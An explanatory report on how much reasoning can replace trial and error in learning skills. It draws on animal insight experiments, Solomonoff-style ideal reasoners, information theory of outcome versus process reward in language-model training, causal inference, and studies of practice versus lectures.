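# Trial and error and pure reasoning in learning a skill

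## What trial and error and pure reasoning are

Trial and error is learning by acting and observing what happens. Pure reasoning is drawing conclusions from what one already knows, without new observations. Someone facing an unfamiliar lock can jiggle the key until it turns, or can think about how such locks work and turn the key correctly the first time. Most people would do a bit of both, so the main question is how much practice thinking can save. Psychologists have argued over this since the 1890s, and engineers have since taken up the same question for machines.

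In this report, a *skill* is the ability to get a certain kind of result reliably, which is different from being able to explain how one gets it. Many cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright, and a physicist who can write down the equations may still fall off. A *trial* is one action, or one whole attempt, whose result the learner observes. Throwing a dart in the dark and never finding out where it lands is therefore not a trial.

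*Feedback* is information about how an attempt turned out. A learner driver gets little feedback from her test if the examiner tells her only that she failed, and much more from the same drive if the examiner goes back over every junction with her.

*Prior knowledge* is everything the learner brings to the first trial, including inherited reflexes, teaching and experience elsewhere, such as handling other objects. Pure reasoning can use only this knowledge. Much of it came from trials that somebody made earlier, so "pure" describes only what the learner is doing now.

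In practice the two are hard to separate. When a learner driver lifts her foot off the clutch and the engine stalls, she concludes that her foot came up too fast and lifts it more slowly the next time. The trial showed her that this engine stalls at that point, which she would not have known otherwise. If she had not then inferred the cause, she might have tried adjusting the mirror or the seat before changing how she moved her foot.

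### Four sources of improvement

Learning to drive also shows the main ways of getting better at something, which can be ordered by how much contact with the world they involve.

*Reasoning alone* involves none. A learner who has never sat in a car but remembers some school physics can work out how braking distance depends on speed. The brakes have to remove the car's energy of motion, which grows with the square of the speed, so the distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is how quickly the car slows down. Take a as 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road. Stopping from 50 km/h then takes about 14 metres and stopping from 100 km/h about 55. Doubling the speed makes the distance four times as long, and she has learned this without frightening anybody. (The 7, though, did not come from reasoning. Someone had to brake a car and measure it.)

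*Simulated trials* run inside a model of the setting where the learner will use the skill. The model can be in a computer or in her head. She can sit in a driving simulator, or lie in bed and imagine going through a roundabout, working out which lane to take, who has priority and when to signal. She acts, gets a result, and adjusts. The result comes from the model, so if the simulator's tyres grip ice better than real tyres do, she will practise for ice that is less slippery than real ice. A rehearsal in her head adds no observation, so strictly it is a form of pure reasoning. But a computer simulator can teach her something new if it contains facts that its engineers knew and she did not.

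*Watching others* gives the learner new observations of real roads, but the actions she observes are somebody else's. From the passenger seat, she can see how early an experienced driver slows down for a bend, but she cannot feel how hard he presses the pedal. Because he rarely skids, she also learns little about how to get out of a skid. Being told things is similar, since an instructor's advice condenses the results of other people's trials. If the learner hears it before she first drives, it becomes part of her prior knowledge.

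The last kind is *real trials*, which take place in the setting where she will use the skill. These are the only trials in which she works this particular clutch with her own foot. But they are slow and come one at a time, and some mistakes are ones nobody wants to make even once. More contact with the world also does not always mean more learning. An hour on an empty motorway may well teach her less than ten minutes in a simulator in which a child runs into the road.

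### Cats and chimpanzees

The classic contrast between the two ways of learning comes from two sets of animal experiments. In *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints his 1898 study, Thorndike (1911) describes shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in sight outside. A cat could open the door by a simple act, such as pulling a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until they happened to hit the mechanism. He then put them back and timed them again. One cat, his number 12, took 160 seconds to get out the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third. It needed 11 seconds by the tenth trial and 7 on the twenty-fourth.

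Thorndike explained the falling times without appealing to understanding. He thought the pleasure of success "stamped in" the impulse that had led to it, while useless impulses gradually died out. In one box, he opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself, and the cats learned to do that too, although licking has no sensible connection with doors. He attributed most of the cats' first scrambling to heredity and some of it to experience. Cats that had already escaped from six or eight boxes, for example, clawed more at loose objects and spent less time trying to squeeze through gaps.

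Kohler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, reports experiments with chimpanzees that he made on Tenerife, most of them in 1914. In each experiment, something blocked the direct way to a piece of fruit but left a roundabout way open. He thought that an observer could tell a real solution from a lucky one because a chimpanzee carries out a real solution as one continuous act, while a lucky one is a string of separate movements that happen to get it the fruit.

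In one test, Wolfgang Köhler threw a banana out of a high window in front of a chimpanzee called Sultan and closed the shutter. By the time Köhler turned round, Sultan was already heading through the door and along the corridor to the playground. Sultan could see hardly any of this route from the room, but he knew the building. This is about as close as an animal experiment gets to showing reasoning from prior knowledge, although Sultan may simply have been following a familiar path.

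In Sultan's most famous solution, the fruit lay outside the bars and he had two hollow bamboo rods, each too short to reach it. He failed for over an hour. He dragged a box to the bars, which didn't help, and pushed one rod towards the fruit with the tip of the other. Kohler put a finger into the open end of a rod as a hint, without effect, and then broke off the experiment. Within about five minutes, the keeper saw Sultan playing idly with the rods. Sultan happened to hold them in a straight line and pushed the thin one into the thick one. He jumped up at once, ran to the bars and began to pull in a banana. On this account, Sultan joined the rods while playing, and only his use of them afterwards involved anything like inference.

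The standard objection is that these animals had prior experience. Kohler himself says that Sultan was already quite expert with sticks when the work began. In 1945, the psychologist Herbert Birch published an experiment that tested how much such experience matters. According to Bandini and Tennie's summary in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (2020), only two of his chimpanzees used a stick to rake in food when they first faced the problem. After three days with access to sticks, all of them solved it within 20 seconds.

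Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, extended the objection with an experiment on pigeons. Over one to eight weeks, they taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot. Separately, they taught the same birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They never taught them to push a box towards a banana. Then they hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else. The birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box for a while, then rather suddenly pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned to climb but not to push never moved the box. Those that had learned to push but not to aim pushed the box all over the floor, and one ended up in the right place after more than 14 minutes.

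This result is strong evidence that a sudden solution does not prove reasoning, since it can be the last few seconds of a learning process that took weeks. It does not show that Sultan reached his solutions in the same way, and the online textbook page *chimp cognition* fairly points out that the pigeon needed long and careful training while Sultan had no special training. But Sultan had lived an ordinary chimpanzee life that included sticks, and nobody recorded what he learned from it.

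It is also unclear what happens during the pause before a sudden solution. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, notes that some critics think researchers have mistaken mental trial and error for insight. Similarly, a commentary on a Tufts University website suggests that the chimpanzees experimented in their minds before they touched the tools. If so, what looks like reasoning may be a series of simulated trials, most of which fail unseen.

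### Missing computation and missing facts

Kohler complained that the cats in the puzzle boxes often could not see how the boxes worked. In one box, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, where the cat could not see it, so even a clever cat could only find out what the loop did by pulling things. Sultan's fruit, bars and rods were all in front of him. The two sets of experiments therefore differed in what the animals could see, as well as in species.

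Chess is the clearest example of ignorance that thinking could in principle remove. A player who knows the rules and sees the board has all the information needed to work out whether White can force a win. The only obstacle is computation, because there are far too many continuations to go through.

A doctor may know a new drug's chemistry and have read every paper about it. But if no one has observed what the drug does in patients, she cannot determine by reasoning alone whether it works, because she is missing a fact about the world.

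A question calls for trial and error, rather than pure reasoning, if two worlds could agree on everything the learner already knows and still differ on the answer. The drug could cure people in one world and do nothing in the other, and the doctor cannot tell by reasoning alone which world she is in. The answer for the chess position could not differ, because the rules and the board determine whether White has a forced win.

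Trial and error is useful even when reasoning could, in principle, give the answer but would take too long. A chess player cannot calculate everything, so he plays practice games to get a feel for which positions tend to go well. It does not matter much whether he practises at home or in a tournament, since the rules are the same, although he cannot work out an opponent's habits from those rules. Reasoning also helps a doctor who has to test drugs to find out whether they work. If five similar drugs have failed, she has reason to expect less of the sixth, and she can work out which experiment would settle the question fastest.

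Most skills involve both kinds of ignorance. A learner driver can work out that doubling her speed quadruples her braking distance, but she has to press the brake pedal to find out how it responds. Some of what she lacks is hard to classify. She may know what her foot should do on the clutch and still be unable to do it in half a second while watching the mirror. She still has to discover something about her own body, and also to speed up a computation she can already do slowly.

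### The same ideas in machine learning

AI researchers use the term *reinforcement learning* for training in which a system acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. Thorndike thought something close to this was happening in his cats. A program that learns to park a car by reinforcement learning at first steers and brakes more or less at random. Whenever the car ends up between the lines, the training makes the movements that led there a little more likely.

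The *reward* is the score the program receives, for instance 1 for a parked car and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. "Brake when the wall is less than half a metre behind" could be one piece of a parking policy, although in modern systems the rule is usually a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will happen after each possible action. For example, given a car's position and a quarter-turn of the steering wheel, it predicts where the car will be a second later. A program with a good world model can try ten ways into a parking space in simulation before it moves the real car.

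A *language model* is a program that predicts how a text continues. After the words "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability. It learns to do this in *pretraining*, the stage before any training by reward. The training procedure has the model predict each next word in a text, such as a recipe, and adjusts it towards the word that came next. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Of the four sources of improvement, pretraining is probably closest to watching others and being told, since so much of the text records what people did and what they concluded from it. What the model learns in pretraining is prior knowledge for any reinforcement learning that follows.

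*Sample efficiency* is how little new data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level. Suppose a seventeen-year-old parks reliably after 20 attempts and a program after 20,000. The teenager is then a thousand times more sample-efficient, if the count starts with the first attempt at parking. But she has spent years steering bicycles and shopping trolleys and judging whether things will fit through gaps, while the program may have begun with nothing. Anyone comparing people with machines has to decide whether to count that earlier experience, which is the same problem that came up with Sultan's sticks.

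## What theory says reasoning can and cannot replace

Sample efficiency has a limit, because an observation contains only so much information. The boldest claim about how far people fall below that limit comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The story presents an argument about how much a very good reasoner could do with very little data.

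### An ideal reasoner

On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one per second, some brighter and some dimmer. After about a month and a half, people have recorded 4,194,304 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), roughly as much data as one small digital photograph. Then the flickering stops for ten years.

Without new data, physicists and cryptographers keep working on what they have, and two theories remain. One is that the pattern is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change in steps according to fixed rules. When the stars start up again, the first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. After a few more pictures, ten years apart, people have worked out most of the physics of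 a universe they have never visited.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

The argument requires a reasoner with unlimited computing power that starts with every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to the simpler ones, a scheme called Solomonoff induction. The reasoner works out exactly what each hypothesis predicts and shifts weight away from those that predict badly. The argument also requires the true laws of physics to be simple, meaning they take little space to write down, so that they start with a decent weight. Finally, the data must bear at least slightly on the question.

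Yudkowsky accepts that one new bit can, on average, eliminate no more than half of the remaining hypotheses, counted by weight. But twenty perfectly informative bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. If a full statement of the laws of physics took 8,000 bits, about as much as a long paragraph of text, then 8,000 perfectly informative bits could in principle single it out. A webcam frame contains many more bits than that.

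The ideal requires unlimited computing power, which nobody has. There are about 2^8,000 hypotheses of that length, a number with over 2,400 digits, and no physical computer could check them one by one. Yudkowsky uses the ideal only as a yardstick, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to it. Limited computing power is also the obstacle in chess. Cleverer methods can get around some of this obstacle, but nobody knows how much.

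The other objection, that many theories can fit the same observations, would stand even with unlimited computing power. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the falling-apple claim by listing other theories that fit the frames. The apple's constant acceleration could mean that masses attract each other, but it could also mean that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that objects accelerate until something stops them. Newton's explanation is not the simplest guess, because it needs an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against it, since they don't visibly move towards each other. More video would not help much, because another frame would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

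He had also tricked his readers. The apple and the grass in his sample pictures came from computer animations whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

titotal is attacking a slightly stronger claim than the one in the story, since he takes it to mean that the reasoner would give these theories a high probability. Having a theory on the list is easier. A defender could add that very few short programs would reproduce a whole video, so the true laws ought to stand out. The trouble is that such a program has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet as well, and those descriptions are much longer than the laws. Slightly wrong laws with a simpler scene could come out ahead.

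The story supports titotal on this point. Its physicists had ten years and every advantage, but they could not choose between two theories until new data arrived. Their reasoning still helped, because it had narrowed the candidate theories so far that 128 bits were enough to decide.

### A four-digit lock

Real learners fall far short of the ideal, and a combination lock illustrates how many tries reasoning can save them. A lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible codes. A thief who knows nothing about the code and tries them in order needs 5,000.5 tries on average, because the right code is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence.

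If he knows two of the digits and which dials they belong to, only 100 codes remain. His average falls to 50.5 tries, so knowing half the code saves him about 99% of the work.

Prior knowledge can help even when it is uncertain. Suppose he suspects that the owner used a birthday, written as day then month. There are 366 such codes. If he tries them first and is right, he needs 183.5 tries on average. If he is wrong, he must also search the other 9,634 codes, which brings his average to 5,183.5. Compared with trying all 10,000 codes in random order, a right guess saves him 4,817 tries on average and a wrong one adds 183, so starting with birthdays is worthwhile if he is even 4% sure.

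Better feedback can do more than either. Suppose the lock is badly made, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. A thief who knows none of the code turns the first dial until it clicks, which takes 5.5 tries on average, and then does the same with the other three. He needs 22 tries on average, fewer than the thief who knew half the code.

A task with N steps and k options at each step can be done in k^N ways. A learner who finds out only whether the whole thing worked needs about half that many tries on average, while one who gets confirmation at each step needs N(k + 1)/2, which grows only as kN. With twelve dials of ten positions each, the averages are 500 billion and 66. AI researchers call a score for only the finished answer an *outcome reward* and a score for each step a *process reward*.

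Many real tasks fall in between. A cook who tastes a sauce as she goes gets feedback at each stage. She can't judge a soufflé until it comes out of the oven, and if it has collapsed, she may not know which step went wrong.

### Waiting for a first success

Most learners try something that seems sensible rather than working through a list, and each attempt succeeds with some probability α. If α stays the same and attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/α attempts on average. To see why, call this average W. The learner always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − α it fails, leaving an average of W attempts still to go. So W = 1 + (1 − α)W, which gives W = 1/α. A forgetful thief who sets the dials at random has an α of 1 in 10,000 and needs 10,000 tries on average, about twice as many as the methodical thief, because he repeats codes that have already failed.

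A learner with a 1% chance of success on each attempt needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, but it has a 37% chance of still having no success after 100. It needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has applied the same reasoning to an untrained language model that guesses the next word from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. He estimates that it would need around 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing the right word at least once.

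Reasoning helps by raising α, the chance that an attempt succeeds, before the first attempt. Raising α from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 saves 9,900 attempts on average, while raising it from one half to certainty saves only one. Reasoning beforehand therefore helps most when blind attempts almost never succeed, provided the learner knows enough to reason from.

Until the first success, the learner sees only failures, and an expected failure tells it very little. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass or fail result is

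h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The first term is the contribution from successes and the second is the contribution from failures.

| Chance of success | Average wait for a first success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt, h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
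| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.00014 | 0.0015 |

The last row shows the thief's first try at the lock. He needs 13.3 bits of information to know the code, and the try gives him 0.0015 bits on average. If he could instead ask yes-or-no questions such as "is the code above 5,000?", he could halve the list of possible codes each time and would need at most 14 questions.

The formula is symmetrical, so a learner who succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bit per attempt. That is one reason to practise on tasks of medium difficulty. A chess player who plays against equals gets close to the maximum information per game without planning it.

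Learners who hear the right answer learn more than those who hear only whether their guess was right. If a learner gave the right answer a probability of p, being told it provides −log₂ p bits, whatever the learner would have guessed. One of Dwarkesh's readers worked out a fair comparison for a learner who gives three possible words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Being told the right word provides 1.49 bits on average, while guessing a word and hearing only "right" or "wrong" provides 0.91. With two possible answers, both kinds of feedback provide the same information, because "wrong" also reveals the right answer.

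For language models the gap can be very large because their attempts are so long. Reinforcement learning often gives one pass or fail for an attempt of hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), while pretraining gives a signal on every token (Beren, 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*). According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token can supply at most 16 bits early in pretraining and only a few bits later. Even at 3 bits each, 100,000 tokens of text would supply up to 300,000 bits, while a pass or fail on an attempt of the same length would supply at most one.

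Bits are a poor measure of skill, though. Many of the bits in a page of text record which of several equally good words the writer chose. A single bit about whether a bridge design would stand could be more useful than all of them.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a theorem about a problem much like the lock, with a language model in place of the thief. The thief's prior knowledge corresponds to the *base model*, a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained by reward. They ask how many scored attempts reinforcement learning needs, given how good the base model is. In the basic version they study, only correct answers change the model.

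The mathematical model is much simpler than a real language model. It writes an answer of N tokens, choosing each one from k options. It scores the options with a weighted sum of features of the text so far, and training changes only the weights. Each question has exactly one correct answer. In the model, there is some ideal set of weights that always scores the correct next token above its rivals by at least a margin γ, as long as all the earlier tokens are correct. A small γ means that right and wrong options look much alike. The outcome reward is always 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else.

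Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability α. Training by outcome reward can then raise that probability to 1 − ε, where ε is the error one is willing to accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of scored attempts is about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ².

The 1/α is again the wait for a first success. In the polynomial case, α shrinks only as some power of the answer's length, so the wait also grows as a power of the length. With α = 1/N², for example, a 100-token answer has an α of 1 in 10,000, which makes the wait long but feasible.

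The exponential case arises when the base model is no better than random guessing. Then α is 1/k^N, and the formula for the work required contains k^N, as it did for the lock without clicks. With 32 options and 128 tokens, k^N is about 10^192, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

A base model is much more likely to answer some questions correctly than others. If the goal is to get no more than 5% of questions wrong, the amount of trial and error needed depends on the 5th percentile of the probabilities that the base model gives to the correct answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the likelihood quantile. If the base model has almost no chance of answering a tenth of the questions correctly, high probabilities on the others will not be enough to reach the goal.

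The paper proves that, in the worst case, no better pretraining method could leave even the hardest questions with a modest α for reinforcement learning to work from. Enough examples to give the model more than a negligible chance on the hardest 5% of questions would also be roughly enough to reduce its error to 5% without any reward. The barrier in the paper's subtitle is that, in the worst case, outcome reward becomes practical only when it is no longer needed.

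With process reward, the model receives feedback after each token on whether the answer is correct so far, and the training required is no longer exponential. It is about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ², even when the base model is no better than chance. In the example, Nk is 4,096. The exponential disappears because the base model only has to guess the next correct token after a correct beginning, rather than a whole correct answer.

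Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a small simulation of their mathematical model, with questions in 32 clusters and answers of the length just mentioned. After pretraining, the correct answer had a probability below one in a trillion in four of the clusters. About four million attempts with outcome reward brought no improvement on those four, as expected from the 1/α rule. With process reward, the average probability of the correct answer in those clusters rose.

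How far this carries over to real language models is uncertain. A real model can change its features during training, and many real questions have thousands of acceptable answers, which raises α. The lower bounds are also for the worst case. They establish that for any method there is some set of questions on which it does this badly, which leaves open how it does on ordinary ones. If hard questions resemble easy ones, practice on the easy ones could raise α on the hard ones before the learner ever solves one. The simulation gave this rather little chance to happen, because its clusters were at right angles to one another, so what the model learned about one carried over only partly to the rest. (Whether reinforcement learning takes real language models beyond their base models is a dispute about experiments, which a later section covers.)

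The positive result for process reward also assumes that somebody can score every step accurately. A teacher who can do that for a proof must know a lot of mathematics. So in many cases process reward brings in someone else's prior knowledge, and the paper leaves open how a system could learn such scores efficiently for itself.

### Noise

So far, the right code has always opened the lock, but in most skills the right action doesn't always succeed. Suppose a basketball player makes 50% of her free throws and wonders whether a new grip would raise this to 60%. That would be a big improvement, but luck strongly affects any short run of shots, and she cannot remove its effect by thinking about grips.

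How many shots does she need? Statisticians usually ask for two safeguards. If the grips are equally good, she should have only a 5% chance of concluding that they differ (5% significance). If the new grip really is at 60%, she should have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The number of shots with each grip is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two safeguards. The middle part measures how much luck there is in a shot with each grip, and 0.1 is the difference she is looking for. The formula gives 384, and slightly more careful versions give 388, so she needs about 390 shots per grip (or per "arm", in statistical terms), or 780 in all. If the new grip would only take her to 55%, she needs around 1,560 per grip, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of shots needed.

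Prior assumptions can greatly reduce the number of shots she needs. If she already knows from years of records that the old grip gives 50%, she only has to test the new one, which takes about 194 shots instead of 780.

Suppose she also knows that the new grip's success rate is either 50% or 60%, and wants to be 95% sure which. Each hit multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each miss multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the true rate is 60%, ten typical shots contain six hits and four misses and multiply the odds by about 1.22. Starting from even odds, she reaches 95% after about 146 shots. If a good coach's arguments had already made her 90% sure, she would need only about 37.

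But if the coach had convinced her of the opposite, so that she started at 10%, she would need about 255 trials. Reasoning beforehand reduces the number of real trials when it points the right way and increases it when it doesn't, and before she starts shooting she cannot tell which it will do.

She could also film the ball and measure how far each shot misses, which gives her more information than recording only hits and misses. Here too, she has to assume that smaller misses now mean more hits later.

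More data only helps with errors that average out. titotal makes this point with his apples. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. The gusts might average out over a vast number of videos, but two apples hanging close together may also change the flow of air in a way that pushes them slightly towards each other every time. More video would then only make the reasoner more confident of a wrong figure. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, watching for longer would not have worked. He had to change the situation, using a ball of about 160 kg, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

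### Causes

Cavendish's enclosure is an intervention, which means setting something to a chosen value and seeing what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has built a theory around the difference between intervening and watching. Pearl (2018) describes a three-level hierarchy that restricts what one can infer about causes. The levels correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

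*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap between seeing and doing with an invented drug. If officials gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. Yet the records make the drug look beneficial, because 74% of the patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not.

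The drug's record looks excellent because doctors give it mostly to the people it helps. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease. The drug saves resistant patients and kills everyone else who takes it. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have that symptom.

More hospital records would not fix this. In an even simpler case, also from Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients take a treatment, and half of each group recovers. In one possible world, the treatment does nothing. In another, a quarter of all patients would recover only if they took it, but they never do. The records from the two worlds are identical, yet treating everybody would leave recovery at 50% in the first and raise it to 75% in the second.

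Their causal hierarchy theorem makes this general. For any set of causal mechanisms, there is always another set that produces exactly the same observations but gives different answers about what some intervention would do. Answering a question about doing therefore requires some knowledge about doing. The third level likewise goes beyond the second, with exceptions so rare that the probability of hitting one would be zero if the mechanisms were drawn at random from any smooth distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither unlimited computation nor unlimited data of the lower kind would change this, so even Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner is subject to it. It could still rank the rival mechanisms by simplicity and choose the simplest, which may often be a good choice, but it could not learn from the observations when that choice was wrong.

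With the right assumptions, however, old records can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in place of an experiment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those required for describing associations.

This works for the invented drug. Suppose an analyst knows that the doctors base their choice on blood pressure, and that anything else affecting that choice is unrelated to survival. She can then split the records by blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 24% of the population, everyone who took the drug survived, compared with 70% of those who did not. Among the other 76%, the figures are about 2% and 31%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it, which is exactly what the experiment would have found. The records already contained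 the blood pressures, and she added a fact about how doctors behave. If she is wrong about that fact, her answer may be wrong too, and the records would not reveal the error.

Researchers often write such assumptions down as a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The important assumptions are the arrows left out, because omitting an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another. A diagram and passive data together are sometimes enough to predict the effect of an intervention, and Bareinboim and colleagues study when they are.

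In some fields, people know the mechanisms and can predict what an action will do without further experiments. Newtonian physics is the standard example. The learner driver could work out her braking distance without braking because earlier physicists had already done the experiments. Much of the text used in pretraining likewise records other people's interventions, so the theorem does not limit a language model to correlations.

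Acting for oneself does not automatically solve the problem either. If the basketball player tries her new grip only on days when she feels fresh, the grip will get the credit for her good days. She is in the same trap as the readers of the hospital records, and the way out is to let a coin decide which grip she uses. (How well people choose their own tests is a question for experiments with learners.)

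Even a perfect experiment leaves some questions open. Suppose a randomised experiment finds that half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered on their own. A randomised experiment of any size would give the same result either way. If a treated patient dies, then either he would have died anyway or the treatment killed him. Nobody can rerun his case without the treatment, so his doctors can only decide which happened from what they know about how the treatment works.

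## Being told, watching and doing: experiments with learners

Online course software records which videos students play, which pages they open and which exercises they try, so researchers can compare being told with doing across thousands of people. *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport*, a 2015 study by Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues, examined an introductory psychology course that Georgia Tech ran in 2013. The course combined video lectures, pages of text and several hundred short exercises. Students could often ask for hints on an exercise, and they found out immediately whether their answers were right.

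### Practice in an online course

Of the 27,720 people who registered, only 1,154 took the final exam. Koedinger and colleagues focused on the 939 of them who had also signed up for the exercises. They called a student a "doer" if she had started more exercises than the median student, and defined "readers" and "watchers" the same way. Students who were low on all three measures scored about 62 out of 110 on the weekly quizzes. Those who read or watched a lot but did few exercises scored about 80. Doers scored about 94, however much they read or watched.

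The researchers also estimated how much each activity contributed, in standard deviations, a measure of spread. In many kinds of data, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Carvalho, McLaughlin and Koedinger (2017) reported in *Is there an explicit learning bias?* that, for 783 students on this course, one standard deviation was 265 exercises or 210 reading activities. In the 2015 estimate, doing one standard deviation more exercises raised a student's quiz score by 0.44 standard deviations, while one standard deviation more reading or watching raised it by about 0.065. The claim that extra practice has over six times the effect comes from this comparison.

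People who do extra exercises may also be keener or better prepared, and might have done well anyway. The invented hospital records had the same problem. Koedinger and colleagues adjusted for each student's score on a test at the start of the course. They then used Tetrad, a program that searches for causal diagrams that fit a set of correlations, and ruled out arrows that ran backwards in time, such as one from the final exam to the exercises. The resulting diagram fitted the data well. But this kind of search usually assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the measured ones, and diligence could easily affect both exercises and scores.

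Their diagram also has an arrow from reading to doing. One standard deviation more reading led to 0.39 standard deviations more exercises, perhaps partly because the exercises were on the same pages as the text. If the diagram is right, the full effect of reading is about 0.065 + 0.39 × 0.44, or 0.24. The effect of doing is then less than twice that of reading, rather than six times.

In a second study, *Is the doer effect a causal relationship?* (2016), Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether diligence explains why students who do more exercises get better scores. A diligent student does more exercises and scores better in every unit. If diligence were the whole explanation, her exercises on memory would predict her score on personality about as well as her score on memory. Instead, exercises predicted scores best within their own unit. Across four courses and more than 12,500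 students, the estimated effect of doing was again about six times that of reading. The test does not rule out every alternative, because a student who loves one topic could both practise it more and do better in it.

The largest replications come from VitalSource, a company that sells courseware with built-in practice questions and so has an interest in the result. *The Doer Effect at Scale* (Van Campenhout, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) analysed seven courses with 18,546 students. A small independent study of a Java programming course, *Can Motivated Students Do More Activities?* (Lekshmi-Narayanan, Asher and colleagues, 2025), found no effect of practice on test scores. Only 92 students had taken both tests, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Students who did more of the exercises did get further through the course.

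Time matters too, since most learners are limited by hours rather than by the number of exercises. Carvalho and colleagues calculated that raising a grade by one standard deviation took 10–20% less time by doing than by reading. That difference is useful, but much smaller than a factor of six.

Lectures and text may also contain facts that the exercises leave out. In the 2015 study, 16% of the students who did many exercises but watched few videos scored in the top quarter on the final exam, compared with 31% of those who did many exercises and watched many videos. The lecturer wrote the exam, and Koedinger and colleagues suggest that he may have asked about things that only his lectures covered.

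### Removing the lecture

Keen students may practise more, and researchers can account for this more directly by deciding at random who practises. In *Students Can Learn More Efficiently When Lectures Are Replaced with Practice Opportunities*, Asher, Sana and colleagues did this with 132 adults who were learning about averages. Some watched an 11-minute lecture. Others answered 20 multiple-choice questions and saw the right answer after each one. A third group did both, and a fourth got no teaching on the subject.

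Practice alone raised scores on a later test by 19 percentage points compared with no teaching. To compare results from different tests, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size, which here was 1.03. With an effect size of 1, the average person in the better group scores higher than about 84% of the other group. With an effect size of 0.5 the figure is about 69%, and with 0.2 it is about 58%.

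People who only practised scored 5 points higher than those who only watched the lecture and 8 points lower than those who did both, but in a group this small either difference could be luck. The difference in speed was clearer, as people who only practised gained an estimated 3.9 points a minute, against 1.2 for the lecture and 1.6 for the combination.

In a second experiment, with 338 undergraduates, the lecture explained two worked examples (problems with step-by-step solutions). The students who practised instead did about equally well on the test after 6.7 minutes of instruction, compared with 15.1 minutes for those given the lecture. In the later journal article, *Practice with feedback versus lecture*, Asher, Sana and colleagues report three experiments and conclude, more cautiously, that practice alone was at least 15% faster.

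So practice can replace a short lecture on an elementary topic. The researchers removed the explanation beforehand, but the students were still told things, because the feedback gave them the correct answers. A long course on a difficult subject could well turn out differently, and Asher and colleagues say it needs testing in real classrooms.

Students are poor judges of which method teaches them best. Only 12% of the adults in the first experiment expected practice alone to prepare people best. Deslauriers (2019) found a similar mismatch in a randomised comparison of university physics classes, where students learned more from active classes but felt that they had learned more from lectures. Discouragement may partly explain this mismatch. In the second experiment on practice, starting without a lecture reduced interest among the less confident students, who could give up on a longer course.

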